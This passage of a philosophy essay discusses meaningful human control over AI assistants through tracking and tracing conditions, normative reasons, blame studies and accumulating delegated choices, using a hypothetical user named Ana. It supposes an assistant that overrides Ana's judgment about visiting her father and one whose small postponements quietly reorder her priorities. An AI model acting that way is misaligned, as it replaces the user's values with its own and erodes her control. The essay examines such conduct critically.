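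A policy can prevent more bad decisions than the veto. If 10 of the 20 bad decisions each day are failures to put her father's calls through, and the assistant follows her rule about his calls 95% of the time, the rule prevents 9.5 bad decisions a day, more than she could stop by reviewing every decision. With a veto, she may also block good decisions by mistake, which a clear rule mostly avoids. Of 100 decisions that she reviews at random, 98 are good, and if she wrongly stopped one in fifty of those, she would block about two good decisions while stopping 0.8 bad ones.

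### Tracking and tracing

Policies and selected reviews both work only if the assistant responds to what matters to Ana, which the theory of meaningful human control requires. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force but nobody had explained in detail what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control.

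They deny that having a human "in the loop" is enough for control. An operator who pushes a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but she may lack the information to do anything else. They also deny that control requires someone to approve each action just before it happens. A person can control a system from far away and long in advance if it meets two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see Roger Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won this year's title. In fact, rain had interrupted play and you were watching a recording of last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year, so your belief is true, but it does not track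 the result because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

An assistant can fail in the same way, by making decisions that match a person's reasons without tracking them. Suppose it books Ana a trip home every month, as she wants, but does so because fares are low on the first weekend of each month. If her father fell ill and she had reason to go every week, it would still book one trip a month.

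The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to recognize that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the company's engineers know that the assistant handles family matters badly but assume that its users will make those decisions, while Ana accepts that her father can blame her but overestimates the assistant. Then each meets only half of the condition, and nobody is in a position to prevent the mistake.

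Musk's analogy does badly on this condition, because he says that the limbic system does not understand at all what the cortex is doing. If people understood AI as little, AI might still serve them very well, but they could not answer for what it did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Their example is a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. She should check it before she takes off, because she won't have time in an emergency, but she also has to trust engineers and inspectors whose work she cannot repeat. They also point out that people can gain control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. Similarly, Ana could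 keep the assistant away from anything that concerns her father.

### Whose reasons count

A system can meet both conditions without being under Ana's control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require it to track human reasons, but these may belong to its designers, its programmers or the legislators who regulate it. An assistant that responded perfectly to its maker's commercial reasons could qualify if those were the relevant ones and somebody at the company understood the assistant and could answer for it. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because he has control of it.

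For autonomy, the relevant reasons have to be Ana's, but "Ana's reasons" is still ambiguous. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to cars that can drive themselves part of the time. When such a car steers right, it may be responding to the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to get home, or her wish to sleep well and do her job properly the next day. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that intentions and plans are not the right things to track. He distinguishes a person's motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires she acts on, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

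Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action. An addict responds to her motivating reasons, such as her craving and her belief that the drug will satisfy it, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. He also argues that reasons must be agent-relative, meaning that different people can have different ones, if tracking is to help show who is responsible. Otherwise, a system that tracked one person's reasons would track everybody's, and tracking could not help identify the responsible person.

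This is convincing as an account of responsibility, but as an account of autonomy it needs a limit. Suppose Ana plans to skip a visit to her father because she believes he is well, but he is going blind. An assistant that tracked only her motivating reasons would cancel her train, while one that tracked normative reasons might keep the booking, and on reflection she would probably be glad. But suppose she knows about his sight and still judges that she should finish her fieldwork first. An assistant that kept the booking because it judged his blindness more important would be replacing her values with its own.

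Veluwenkamp distinguishes mistakes about the facts from mistakes about what the facts give someone reason to do. Alida could be wrong about the weather, or she could fail to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. An assistant can correct Ana's factual mistakes, preferably by telling her about them, without taking over her decision. It can also argue with her about how much the facts should count, but if it acts on its own answer, it takes over the decision.

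Kozlovski argues that the theory of meaningful human control has neglected cases in which a person's reasons, taken together, do not favour a single option. If Ana has equally good reasons to go home this weekend and to finish a grant application, an AI assistant could track her reasons perfectly and still have to choose between the two. Her reasons would not explain its choice, so there is a strong case for returning such decisions to her.

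### Who gets the blame

People's judgements of blame only partly follow these conditions. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments with 780 participants in total. Participants read about a hospital patient who died after an AI system wrongly gave them low priority. They then rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

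In the first experiment, it made little difference whether the AI needed the nurse's authorisation or she only stepped in when necessary. Removing her from the process had a very large effect on how responsible participants thought she was, and a smaller but substantial effect on their ratings of the IT staff and the board. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board, although these effects were small by the usual standards. Their ratings of the nurse did not change significantly. The experiment varied tracking and tracing together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

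If people judge Ana as they judged the nurse, her father will blame her about equally whether or not the assistant responds to her reasons, as long as she has some power to intervene. A company could exploit this by giving its users a veto that stops very little, so that the users would take much of the blame for decisions they hardly controlled.

### Small choices that add up

Richter thinks people can delegate both operational and strategic work to AI and keep their moral autonomy. In operational work, they can leave the choice of means almost entirely to a reliable system. In strategic work, they can let it do part of the choosing and ranking of goals, as long as they can understand, assess, challenge and interrupt what it does. On this view, the amount of thinking AI does is not by itself a threat to moral autonomy.

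One of Richter's cases shows how hard the strategic condition is to meet. Cora, an imaginary patient, has an implant that detects signs of depression in her brain and automatically stimulates the brain in response. At a funeral, the implant might lift her mood when she has good reason to be sad, because it registers her brain activity and not the occasion. Richter thinks the device should ask her first, but he admits that this seems impractical if it happens several times a day. Asking would be much less practical still for a system that made a thousand decisions a day.

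A more basic objection is that small delegated choices can add up to a large one. Suppose Ana means to visit her father every four weeks during her three years abroad, or 39 times, but has not made this a rule. Each time, her reasons for going that weekend and for waiting are evenly balanced, and the assistant postpones the visit by two weeks for a reason such as a cheaper fare or a deadline. She ends up visiting every six weeks, or 26 times. She could have understood and reversed any of these postponements, and none of them went against her reasons. But together they led to 13 fewer visits, and she never decided to make her father a lower priority.

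Richter could reply that the bookings together reorder Ana's goals, so his condition applies to the whole series as well as to each booking. This is a good reply, but it means the assistant must report totals and trends to Ana, since she cannot challenge a pattern she has not noticed. Telling her after six months that she had made four visits instead of six would give her more control than asking her to approve each train.

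Krook thinks accumulation will eventually become irreversible, because it will be illogical for people to decide for themselves and get worse results. This is plausible for fares and visa rules, but a result can be worse only by some standard. If Ana's reasons do not settle how often she should visit her father, the assistant, however intelligent, has no better answer that she would be irrational to ignore.

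Krook also expects institutions to start favouring AI's faster decisions and resisting human ones. Ana could not prevent this by reasoning well. She would still have her policies and her veto, but her employer might accept only schedules that the assistant had drawn up, or an insurer might charge her more whenever she overrode the assistant's travel plans.
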